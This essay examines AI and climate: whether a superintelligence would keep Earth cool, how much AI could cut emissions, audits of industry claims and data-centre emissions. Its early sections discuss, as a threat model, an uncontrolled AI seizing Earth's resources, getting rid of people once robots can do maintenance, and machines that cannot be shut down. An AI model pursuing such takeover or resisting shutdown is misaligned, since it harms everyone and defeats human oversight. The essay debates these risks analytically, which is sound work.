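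The atmosphere is probably safe. Lifting it out of the Earth's gravity would take about 3 × 10²⁶ joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 80 years, and the sea would then begin to evaporate and replace it with water vapour. Using mirrors would be far easier. The second half of the objection is much stronger, and it does not depend on machines using the planet down to its core. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) summarises the fear that an uncontrolled superintelligence would seize the Earth's resources and cover its surface with data centres and energy infrastructure. The planet's temperature could still be very good if that happened.

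### Would machines need people?

When BBC Science Focus asked Lovelock what people would contribute, he said their role would be "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But a superintelligence is by definition better than people at almost every intellectual task, so it should have little need for their intelligence.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* uses chess to argue that a superintelligence would not need human help. A human working with a chess program plays better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. The page adds that a superintelligence would not need people for a different point of view either, because it could get more variety by designing many different AI minds, which would also use less energy than people do. This reasoning is persuasive about people as a means to some other end. It does not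 cover a machine that wants people around for their own sake, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is unlikely for separate reasons.

An AI that got rid of people today would soon lose its electricity, because machines still depend on people, more for physical work than for thinking. Fortune (2026) notes that data centres and power grids need constant work by electricians, utility crews and technicians, and that more than 45% of US infrastructure is in poor or mediocre condition. Those workers in turn rely on miners, truck drivers and chip factory staff for spare parts.

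Robots could end that dependence. *The industrial explosion* describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, and the very strong economic incentives people would have to start the process. A machine that meant to do without people could act before robots were able to do every job, as long as it was confident of learning the remaining jobs before its spare parts ran out. If it was wrong, it would die too, which gives it some reason for caution.

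A machine's dependence on people would also give them limited protection, because it would be a reason to keep some of them alive and working only for as long as the machine needed them. Running the mines and power stations takes far fewer than eight billion people, and the workers could live wherever the weather was still bearable.

### Would machines remake the Earth for hardware?

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written about Landry's work, believe that self-sustaining machines would make the Earth unlivable even if no machine or person intended it. Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence" in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, where "substrate" means the physical material a thing is made of. Parts wear out, so machines that maintain themselves must run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that replace them. This work changes the surroundings in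 countless small ways. Some of the changes happen to help certain parts or programs last and multiply, so those parts and programs become more common. They argue that, over time, the environment drifts towards conditions that suit hardware.

Hardware and people are suited to quite different conditions. People need air, water and roughly room temperature. Electronics work across a wider range of temperatures and pressures, but oxygen, damp and salt corrode them. A machine's ideal Earth might well be cool, and it might also be dry and have no oxygen.

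Ellen argues that the machines or their designers could not fully correct the drift, because a correction system removes only the changes it can detect and lets the rest spread. He reports Landry's estimate that the process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. He gives reasons for the speed, such as factories' ability to reproduce hardware in days or months, but no calculation.

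Landry does not think people could wall themselves off either. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of his dialogue *No People as Pets*, argues that the barrier between the machine world and the living one would have to be perfect forever, since a single pinhole could let through something that multiplied until it consumed everything on the other side.

A reader of Ellen's post objected that a superintelligence could keep many copies of itself that constantly checked one another and switched off any that had changed. The reader added that it could put most of its industry on uninhabited planets, and that if the problem had no solution, it could recognize this and shut itself down. Ellen replied that comparing copies will catch a corrupted bit but not every software virus or every interaction between factories. She also said the reader was assuming the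 conclusion by supposing the machine would be aligned enough to shut itself down.

He has a point about the factories, but the argument requires much more than some effects escaping control. Those effects would have to accumulate for centuries in a direction that kills people, while a machine far cleverer than any engineer fails to stop them. Natural selection is powerful among things that copy themselves and pass on their variations. It has much less effect on parts that a factory makes from a fixed design, because a part that pollutes more does not usually get copied more. *Substrate Needs Convergence* introduces the theory as showing that safe coexistence is impossible in principle, which is much more than the argument supports.

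It works rather better as a reply to Lovelock. If cyborgs evolve as he expected, the air and water, as well as the temperature, might settle at whatever suits the cyborgs.

### Computing in orbit

Lovelock thought the cyborgs would stay on Earth because nowhere else in the Solar System was better, as he told BBC Science Focus. He was right about Mars, at least for people, but a computer in a suitable orbit has almost constant sunlight and no weather. Companies are now interested in putting data centres in orbit. Zhu and Zhu cite a plan by Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, and welcome the idea as a way to keep the heat of computing away from living things.

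Computers are hard to cool in space, even though it is very cold, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and all of it has to leave as radiation. A radiator at 60°C emits about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator.

Launching also heats the Earth, and Zhu and Zhu want each data centre to spare the Earth more heat than its launch releases. That looks achievable. A rocket the size of SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to carry 100 tonnes, releasing about 50 trillion joules. If those 100 tonnes ran 5 megawatts of computing that would otherwise have heated the Earth, they would offset the launch's heat in about four months. But the CO2 from the launch would keep warming the planet for much longer.

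Moving data centres into orbit would solve the heat problem before it ended the machines' dependence on people. Chips, rockets and repairs would still come from the ground, and without them a data centre in space would stop working within years. If machines later mined and manufactured in space, they could do without the Earth altogether. A reader of the newsletter Forethought pointed to a 2013 paper in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg imagine dismantling Mercury over about three decades to build solar collectors around the Sun. Another reader worried that there would be no real way to shut such machines down.

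This would weaken the case that machines will overheat the Earth, since they could grow faster elsewhere. It would weaken Lovelock's case just as much, since a machine in orbit would not need to cool the Earth. Collectors around the Sun could also block sunlight on its way to the Earth, whether or not anyone meant them to.

### Other reasons to keep life

A machine with no practical use for the living world might still find it interesting. Forests and reefs are the result of nearly four billion years of trial and error, and destroying them would destroy information that nobody could work out again from scratch. This argument would have appealed to Lovelock, who told BBC Science Focus that the cosmos might be moving towards information, with the bit as its most basic property.

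However, a machine could keep much of the information in living things without keeping them alive. If there are 10 million species and each genome takes up a gigabyte, the total is 10 million gigabytes, which a modest data centre can hold. Genomes leave out a great deal, including how animals learn and how the species in a forest depend on one another, so a curious machine would have reason to keep some living examples, though a few reserves might be enough. This makes Lovelock's comparison with Kew Gardens less comforting, because Kew holds an enormous variety of plants on about 130 hectares.

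Machines might also value living things for themselves, as many people do. *Epistle to the successor* (2025) is a letter to future AIs that asks them to be kind to life on Earth, and it looks for reasons that would persuade a mind of any physical make-up. It is hard to know whether such reasons exist. A surer way, if anyone can manage it, is to build machines that care from the start. Chivers makes a similar point in UnHerd when he says that the outcome depends on how people build these systems and what they tell them to do. (Telling them badly is a danger of its own.)

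If alignment succeeds, the case for partnership doesn't depend on Lovelock's premise that machines would need a cool Earth themselves. A machine that valued people would try to keep the planet cool for their sake, even if its own circuits worked well at 100°C.

### What a shared interest in temperature secures

As long as most of the machines' hardware is on Earth, a runaway greenhouse effect would harm both machines and people. A machine that understood this would work to prevent it without being told to, and if Lovelock was right about asteroids and volcanoes, it might also want a margin of safety. This common interest could eventually be valuable as the Sun ages.

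A stable temperature is only a small part of what people mean by a good climate. A machine could hold the average temperature exactly where it is today, using mirrors to shade the Earth and offset the heat of its reactors, while people starved because it had covered the farmland with factories. Its need for human labour would give people some bargaining power at first, so they should settle what it values, or who controls it, before robots can do the maintenance.

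## What could advanced AI add to climate work, and what has it added so far?

The leaders of the big AI companies expect AI to help the climate through inventions, whatever goals the AI has. Whether these inventions would be enough depends largely on how quickly people build and use them.

### What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis expect

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promises the most. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, which points to the early 2030s or somewhat later. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* highlighted the triumphs he expects to follow: "fixing the climate", a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. His essay doesn't explain how AI would fix the climate. In a reply for MIT Technology Review, Temple (2024) called this a promise "that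 no one is in a position to make" and said that Altman had misunderstood the nature of the problem.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei claims much less than Hattiangadi and colleagues' paraphrase suggests. He discusses climate change in only four sentences, in a section on poverty. He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, making mitigation "far less costly and disruptive". He also says that technology isn't the only thing holding back progress.

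The more useful suggestion in Amodei's essay is to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as he calls powerful AI, would soon be limited by things other than intelligence. Experiments take time, data may not exist, chaotic systems such as the weather stay hard to predict, and the laws of physics can't be changed. People's laws and habits would also limit an AI that respected them.

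For carbon removal, at least, physics leaves a lot of room. CO2 makes up only about 0.043% of the air, and separating it takes a minimum amount of energy:

minimum energy per mole = R × temperature × ln(1 ÷ 0.00043) ≈ 19 kilojoules

(R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per degree, and the temperature is 298 degrees above absolute zero.) That comes to about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Today's machines use something like 2,000, mostly as heat. Using them to remove the 4.3 billion tonnes a year in UNEP's lowest path would take energy equal to more than a quarter of the world's electricity. A machine at the theoretical limit would need less than 2%. No real machine will get that close, but a superintelligence that found a much better sorbent, the material that soaks up the CO2, would greatly reduce the energy needed.

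Amodei's best-known forecast, that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, is about biology. Some of his reasons don't carry over to energy. He points out that people generally use a medicine once it has been developed, and he gives nuclear power as an example of a working technology held back by regulation or misplaced fear.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is more pessimistic about people. In an interview by Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he doubted that countries would act together quickly enough to do anything meaningful about the climate. He saw no solution except more technology, and compared AI to the cavalry. In a podcast transcribed by Versolexis, he described better batteries and a room-temperature superconductor as "root node" problems, which open the way to many other advances once solved. He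 told Fortune (2026) that a golden era of discovery was 10 or 15 years away.

AI could make energy equipment cheaper, which is a good reason to want its help, but the energy would still not be close to free. Hassabis thinks that with fusion, the best possible batteries and superconductors, energy should cost "basically zero". But sunlight is already free, and solar power still costs money because somebody has to pay for panels, land, wires and loans. A fusion plant's fuel would be almost free too, but the plant itself would be a large and complicated machine that somebody has to pay for.

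Technology that is expected to succeed where collective action fails still needs some cooperation, since governments have to approve power lines and somebody has to finance them. Hassabis could fairly answer that selling a cheaper product takes much less cooperation than enforcing a treaty. Solar panels, for example, spread partly because people wanted cheap electricity.

### Proofs, proteins and power grids

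AI's record in mathematics makes the first half of this argument plausible. In July 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof solved three of the four in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI systems have since moved on to famous open problems.

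The differences between power grids and mathematical proofs limit how AI can learn to help with the climate. A computer can check a whole proof because everything that decides whether it is correct is in the text. How a grid behaves depends on the weather, ageing equipment and settings chosen by hundreds of separate companies. When almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds in April 2025, investigators needed months to work out the causes. An AI can learn from millions of mistakes in Lean, a proof-checking program, with almost no consequences. Nobody would let it learn that way on a national grid, so it has to practise on simulations that leave things out.

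Once one person has a proof, everyone can have it, but each control room has to adopt a better way of running a grid separately, and factories have to make a better battery millions of times.

Proteins fall somewhere in between. Amodei counts AlphaProteo, a specialised DeepMind model that designs new proteins, among the revolutionary breakthroughs in biology. When DeepMind tested it in 2024, 88% of its designs for one viral target bound to it, but none of its designs worked for a protein involved in arthritis. Researchers had to make and test the proteins in a laboratory to find this out. Climate researchers would need to run the same kind of test on an enzyme designed to capture CO2, and then check whether it survives for months in a working carbon-capture plant.

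### How a battery material reaches the grid

Lithium iron phosphate, or LFP, now goes into most new grid batteries. Its history shows where a superintelligence might have saved time.

In 1997 John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas reported that LFP could take in and release lithium, as a battery electrode must, without cobalt, which is expensive. A computer could probably find such a material much faster today. In 2024 Chi Chen and colleagues at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a search for solid battery materials that began with 32 million candidates. Specialised models predicted which ones would be stable and conduct well, and slower physics calculations checked those. About 80 hours of computing narrowed the list to 18. The team then made one, which needs up to 70% less lithium than some existing materials.

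Making the material and getting it to work is slower. LFP conducts electricity badly, and researchers took several years to get around this by shrinking the particles and coating them with carbon. A very intelligent machine might have found the answer immediately, but it would still have needed a laboratory to confirm it. Robots can now do some of that laboratory work day and night.

The next step is a pilot plant, which makes enough cells to test whether the material can be produced reliably and how long it lasts. A grid battery that charges once a day for 15 years goes through about 5,500 cycles, which would take 15 months in a laboratory running 12 cycles a day. Kristen Severson and colleagues showed in 2019 that a machine-learning model could predict a cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, with an error of about 9%. But they trained it on cells of one known type, and a new material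 has no such record to learn from. Some kinds of ageing also depend more on time than on use.

Mass deployment was the slowest stage for LFP. Small firms were selling cells by the mid-2000s, but it took until 2024 for LFP to reach nearly half of the world's electric-car batteries. Chinese manufacturers did most of the scaling up, first for buses, while a patent agreement kept their cells largely out of other markets until 2022. Even without such an obstacle, growing from one gigawatt-hour of batteries a year to 1,000 takes ten doublings, or 20 years if output doubles every two years. An AI could design better factories and perhaps halve the doubling time, but people or robots would still have to build the mines and factories.

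A battery reduces CO2 emissions only if a fossil plant burns less fuel because of it. A 500-megawatt gas plant that runs half the time produces 6 gigawatt-hours a day and emits about 0.9 million tonnes of CO2 a year. In a sunny place, about 1.25 gigawatts of solar panels and 3 gigawatt-hours of batteries could replace most of that output. The owner might then run the plant less, which cuts emissions almost as much as closing it. But if the owner has a contract that pays for the plant's output for another 15 years, somebody has to buy out the contract or change the law. A better battery makes replacing the plant cheaper, but intelligence does not otherwise speed it up much.

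The effect of faster discovery on the whole chain follows from a formula that computer engineers use:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original total time taken by the step that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that step has become. LFP took 27 years to go from publication to use in nearly half of car batteries. If the search before that took two years, f is 2 ÷ 29, or about 0.07, and even if s is a thousand, the whole process speeds up by only 7%. If AI also halved the 27 years after the discovery, the total would fall from 29 years to about 14.

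That calculation omits the optimists' best argument, which is that a better discovery can also speed up the later steps, because people adopt cheaper products sooner. If AI had found a material half the price of LFP, carmakers would have needed less persuasion to build the factories. This is roughly what Amodei means by making mitigation less costly, and it's plausible. The argument is stronger for products that people buy for themselves than for carbon removal, which has no natural customer at any price above zero.

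### How many tonnes could AI save?

The best-known academic estimate comes from Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*. Nicholas Stern is an economist at the London School of Economics, and several of his co-authors work for Systemiq, a consultancy. They estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, compared with a future in which countries keep the climate pledges they have announced. The saving comes from three sectors that together produce nearly half of global emissions:

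| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (billion tonnes) | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) | AI's assumed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | 1.8 | Better forecasts and grid management |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | 0.9–3.0 | Tastier and cheaper substitutes |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | 0.5–0.6 | Shared trips, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers |

The researchers rated each low-carbon product on its price, its appeal and how easily people can get it, using five colours from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2). They combined the three ratings into one score, using weights based partly on expert advice. They then converted each score into a market share using an S-curve based on how quickly earlier technologies spread. They rated each product for 2035 twice, with and without AI, and converted the difference in market share into tonnes of emissions. For power and shared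 cars, they also added efficiency gains.

The researchers therefore rely on judgement for the effect of AI. If they assume that AI will make plant-based meat taste as good as beef, they can use the curve to estimate how many people will switch, but their method doesn't test whether AI will improve the taste that much. In their most ambitious case, substitutes take 27–50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8–14% without AI. Meat and dairy account for nearly all of the difference between the low and high totals, so the high total depends mostly on the forecast for food.

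The power figure also looks high. It is based on the assumption that AI could raise the output of wind and solar farms by up to 20% without added capacity. Fossil plants emit about 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so saving 1.8 billion tonnes means replacing about 2,250 terawatt-hours of their electricity a year, roughly half of the world's wind and solar output in 2024. Forecasting mainly helps operators use electricity they would otherwise waste and keep fewer fossil plants on standby. Most countries waste only a few per cent of their wind and solar power, though that share tends to grow as they build more.

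Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects, such as people driving more because AI has made driving cheaper. They also left out other sectors and any AI better than today's, so their figure could be too low. Their data are not public, which makes this hard for others to check.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, used a different method and reached a smaller number. It estimated what would happen if existing AI applications spread widely. IEA's *AI and climate change* puts the saving at 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as saying this equals about 5% of energy-related emissions. The applications include finding methane leaks sooner, tuning the fuel mix in cement kilns to save a little over 2% of their energy, and choosing better routes and driving styles to save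 5–10% of a vehicle's fuel.

Savings like these would reduce warming only slightly. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming under current policies. If the IEA's saving of 1.4 billion tonnes a year continued from 2035 to 2100, it would total 91 billion tonnes and prevent about 0.04°C. Stern's upper figure would prevent about 0.16°C over the same period. That estimate treats all the gases as CO2, which is a rough approximation for methane from cattle.

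The IEA also warned that there was "currently no momentum" behind wide adoption, so the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Companies often lack the data, digital equipment or skilled staff they need. Driverless cars could also draw people away from trains and buses and cancel some of the savings. The agency's later report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, found little improvement. The energy sector still struggles to adopt the tools, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. In RiEnergia, IEA analysts said that both the fear that AI will supercharge climate change and the hope that AI alone will solve it are overstated.

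Neither estimate covers what a superintelligence could do. The IEA explicitly excluded breakthroughs, and Stern and colleagues considered AI in its current form. Someone who expects Altman's future can reasonably call both estimates too cautious, but has no estimate to replace them, only a general belief that a superintelligence would find large savings.

### What AI has measurably done

Weather forecasting offers the best evidence, because forecasters can compare every prediction with the weather that follows. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model every day alongside its conventional one. The conventional model solves the equations of physics on a supercomputer, while the AI model was trained on decades of past weather data. The centre found the AI model up to 20% better on some measures, and estimated that it used about a thousandth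 as much energy per forecast as the conventional model.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model had its first full test in the 2025 Atlantic season. According to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a researcher at the University of Miami, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US weather model. One season has few storms, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

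To forecast floods, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained a model on records from 5,680 river gauges and tested it on rivers whose gauges it had not seen. This is a good test because many poor countries have few gauges. The model's warnings of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. Google's Flood Hub now issues alerts in more than 80 countries. Five days' notice lets people leave and take their animals, but it doesn't protect their houses, so Stern and colleagues go too far when they say that such alerts allow the damage to be avoided.

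All of these are specialised models that predict weather or water and can't hold a conversation. They mainly help people adapt to climate change. They cut emissions only indirectly, for example when a grid operator who trusts the wind forecast keeps fewer gas plants running as backup.

DeepMind tested a model that predicted the output of Google's wind farms in the central United States 36 hours ahead. The forecasts let the farms promise electricity in advance, which DeepMind reported raised the monetary value of the power by roughly 20% compared with making no promises at all. The turbines produced no more electricity, and that comparison doesn't show how much CO2 the forecasts saved.

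AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. A wire can safely carry more current on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, but operators often set a fixed limit that assumes bad conditions. With models that predict the wire's temperature, they can raise the limit when the weather allows. The IEA projects that wide use of existing AI in the electricity sector could free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity and save up to $110 billion a year.

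Controlled tests have shown energy savings in buildings. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind let a learning system run the cooling at two commercial sites and compared it with the usual controls. It used 9% less energy at one and 13% less at the other. These savings are close to the IEA's figure of around 10% for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. However, the test covered only two sites, and both already had modern controls and plenty of sensors, which most buildings lack.

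AI's largest reported numbers come from materials discovery, which has so far produced the least practical benefit. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME model predicted more than 2 million new crystal structures, which Stern and colleagues cite as over 45 times the number previously identified. But DeepMind considered only about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising, and a material predicted to be stable may still be useless or impossible to make. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley then reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

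Microsoft's MatterGen, which its developers described in Nature in January 2025, proposes materials that should have a property the researcher specifies. In one test, the team asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and had a laboratory make one of the suggestions. Its measured resistance was 169 gigapascals. Coming within 20% on the first try is encouraging, but the test covered only one material, and resistance to compression doesn't make a material able to store electricity.

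Climate researchers also use AI in their own work. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 8,500 publications across eight areas, including fresh water, cities, oceans and collective decisions. They see vast potential, for instance in finding patterns that were too complex to study before, and say that responsible use of AI in this research is urgently needed. They also acknowledge that AI has a growing footprint and that researchers dispute whether it will reduce emissions in the long term. Google DeepMind paid for the project's workshop and some of the research time, and two of the paper's authors work there.

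That review provides a small example of what a general language model can do for climate work. The team used one from the Chinese company DeepSeek to help analyse the thousands of papers, which probably saved them a lot of reading. Nobody could say how many tonnes of CO2 this saved, and the same is true of most of the help that chatbots give engineers and officials.

### An audit of the industry's claims

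In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), energy analyst Ketan Joshi checked what sort of AI the industry has in mind when it promises to help the climate. Campaign groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels commissioned the work. He went through eight prominent sources: two chapters of the IEA's report on energy and AI, Stern's paper, Google's sustainability report, and four documents by Microsoft or one of its executives. They contained 154 separate claims that AI would reduce emissions. For each claim, he recorded the type of AI and the best evidence the source gave.

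Joshi classed 150 of the claims, or 97%, as being about "traditional" AI, such as systems that forecast wind or recognise objects in satellite images. Only four concerned general chatbots and similar products, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft playbook. One was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster. He found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

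The evidence was also thin. Published academic papers supported 26% of the claims and corporate publications 29%, while 36% had no evidence. Joshi traced Google's popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030 to a 2021 blog post by a consulting firm, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. The IEA's statement that AI can avoid up to half of wasted building materials traces to the website of a company that sells cost estimates.

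The most instructive case is Google's Solar API, which uses aerial images to judge how much sunlight a roof gets. The company said the tool would help its partners to cut emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times what it took to run. A footnote shows that this is the total saving from all the solar panels that the tool had a part in. The right comparison is with the panels that people would have installed anyway:

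saving from the tool = 6 million tonnes × share of the panels that nobody would have installed without it

If the tool was decisive for one roof in twenty, it saved 300,000 tonnes. That is still far more than the 1,000 tonnes it emitted, so the larger number isn't needed to show that the tool was worthwhile. Stern and colleagues make a similar mistake when they illustrate the potential of smart thermostats with the 3.5 million tonnes of CO2 that UK households could save by turning the heating down by a degree, which people can do by hand.

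Joshi's 97% figure is partly a result of his definitions. He treated generative systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on UN climate reports, as traditional AI, along with claims too vague to classify. He also counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions, so a forecast for a national grid has the same weight as a tip about packaging. Stern's result is that AI would bring the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path by 2035, which Joshi misdescribes as a 36% cut in global emissions.

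His conclusion that a net benefit from AI is "utterly implausible" also goes further than his evidence, which shows only that companies have not proved their case. He himself says some of the examples rest on published work and measured reductions.

When the Guardian asked for responses, Google defended its estimates, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not reply, according to e-mc2.gr's repost, *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. Such claims continued after the audit. Joshi's follow-up that September, *NVIDIA’S AI Climate hoax* (2026), disputed chipmaker Nvidia's statement that there is a "consensus" that AI will be a net benefit for the climate. Nvidia did not respond before his deadline.

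Despite these criticisms, Joshi's central point holds that a benefit from one kind of AI doesn't justify the energy use of another. He quotes David Rolnick, a co-founder of the group Climate Change AI, who says that the systems useful for climate work are mostly not the ones that use the most power, and that people could have the former without the latter. This is clearly true of wind forecasts and flood warnings, but it could become less true of discovery as general-purpose models get better at research. If one of them finds the better sorbent, the energy used to train it will be part of the energy that discovery required. Even then, most chatbot use would be unrelated to that work.

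## Does AI cause more warming than it prevents?

Data centres cause about half a per cent of the world's fossil CO2 emissions, and AI could in principle prevent more than that. The greater danger is that AI speeds up economic growth while the economy still runs largely on fossil fuels.

### Three channels

In a 2022 paper in Nature Climate Change, Lynn Kaack, David Rolnick and colleagues sorted AI's effects on emissions into three categories. Computing covers the electricity used to train and run AI models, and the emissions from making the chips and building the data centers. Immediate applications are the tasks people use AI for, such as forecasting wind, which cuts emissions, or finding oil, which raises them. System-level effects come from changes AI makes to the whole economy, such as making goods cheaper.

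A driverless car affects emissions through every channel. Its onboard computer uses power, but its smoother driving saves fuel. Its owner may also move further from work because commuting takes less effort.

Computing is the easiest channel to measure, while system-level effects are the hardest and may be the largest. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) tried to combine all three channels in a single calculation.

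### What data centres emit

Data centres used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, almost as much as France, according to a UN University report cited in Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead*. *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) reports that the UN researchers expect data centres to use 935 terawatt-hours in 2030, nearly 3% of the world's electricity, and to emit 399 million tonnes of CO2. At the same rate of 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, they would have emitted about 190 million tonnes in 2025.

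Much of this has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also handle email, films and bank records. But AI is growing fastest. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, according to an IEA figure quoted in COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. The IEA's 2025 scenarios for electricity use by all data centres in 2030 ranged from 669 to 1,246 terawatt-hours. Its latest projection, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), falls within that range.

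Even the 2030 figure would do little to the temperature by itself. If data centres emitted 399 million tonnes a year from 2030 to 2100, the total would be 28 billion tonnes:

warming = 0.45°C × (28 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013°C

That is about a third of the warming AI would prevent if it delivered the savings the IEA estimates are possible. The comparison is a little unfair, because the data centres will certainly use the electricity and nobody knows whether companies will make the savings. It also leaves out emissions from building data centres and making chips. Estimates for around 2020 ran from 38 to 330 million tonnes, largely because researchers disagreed about what to count.

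The most detailed study of individual buildings covers the United States. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, explains how a Harvard team found 403 of the country's largest data centres. No public list exists, so the researchers made their own and checked every building against satellite images. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, the study's June preprint, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) put the average capacity at 39.9 megawatts. Their electricity estimate follows from this:

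electricity = 403 × 39.9 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 terawatt-hours a year

The 0.58 is their estimate of the average share of full capacity at which the centres ran. They could not observe this share, so they also tried values from 0.48 to 0.70, which gave 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. The result for 0.58 is 1.8% of US electricity, and about a quarter of that 1.8% goes to Virginia.

The team estimated emissions by assuming that each data centre draws on the power plants in its region in proportion to what they generate. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, and emissions came to 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 in the year to April 2025, about as much as Denmark's. The last peer-reviewed estimate, for 2018, was 10.5 million tonnes. Outside experts told the Associated Press that the method was reasonable given how little companies disclose, according to WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude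 of US data center pollution* (2026).

The electricity figure is probably more reliable than the emissions figure. In the June preprint, the team estimated that the same 82 terawatt-hours produced 45 million tonnes of emissions, and described the data centres' power as 48% dirtier than the US average. The published total works out at about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, below the preprint's US average of 370. Regional averages may also miss the emissions a new data centre adds. If a grid already uses all its wind and nuclear power, the extra electricity has to come from another source, often a gas plant.

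Companies can report lower emissions because they can subtract the clean power they pay for, even when it reaches the grid elsewhere. Google reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 but that their energy emissions fell 12%. Its total emissions were still 51% higher than in 2019. Microsoft reported a 23% rise between 2020 and 2024. None of the companies that Bisnow examined could say unequivocally that it had cut its emissions.

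The US figures are out of date because the Harvard data stop in April 2025. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI servers in the United States could add 24–44 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2030. At the upper end, AI servers alone would emit far more than all 403 data centres in the Harvard study did together.

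### Savings that turn into extra use

When something becomes more efficient it also becomes cheaper to use, so people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that disappears:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If AI route planning is expected to cut a delivery firm's fuel use by 10%, but cheaper deliveries bring in more orders and the cut is only 7%, the rebound is 30% of the expected saving. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total fuel use rises. William Stanley Jevons thought this had happened with coal in Victorian Britain, where better steam engines made steam power worth using in more places.

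Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that rebound across the whole economy may cancel more than half of the energy saved by greater efficiency. If rebound cancelled half of the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes, the remaining 0.7 billion would still be more than data centres are likely to emit in 2030. Rebound of that size would therefore not be enough to show that AI causes more warming than it prevents.

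Driverless cars could do much worse. In 2018 Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week, to imitate owning a car that drives itself. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%. If AI driving saved 10% of the fuel per kilometre but people drove 83% further, fuel use would rise by 65% (0.9 × 1.83 = 1.65). The sample was very small, and a week with a free chauffeur is a novelty, so the real effect is probably smaller. The cars would save fuel only if the distance driven rose by less than about 11%.

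Eric Masanet and colleagues found that data centres' energy use per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year after 2010. At that rate, total electricity use stays flat if computing grows by 25% a year, which is roughly what happened in the 2010s. If energy use per unit fell by another 20% in 2025, a 50% rise in AI's electricity use means that AI computing grew by almost 90%. Some of that growth wasn't rebound, because it came from AI becoming able to do new things that companies would have paid for even at the old prices.

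### Finding more oil

Oil and gas companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, steer drills and predict when pumps will fail. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's data and machine-learning tools could help Exxon raise output in the Permian Basin, the largest US oilfield, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. A barrel emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2 when burned, so the extra oil would emit about 7 million tonnes a year. Global emissions would rise by less, because some of the new oil would replace oil from other producers.

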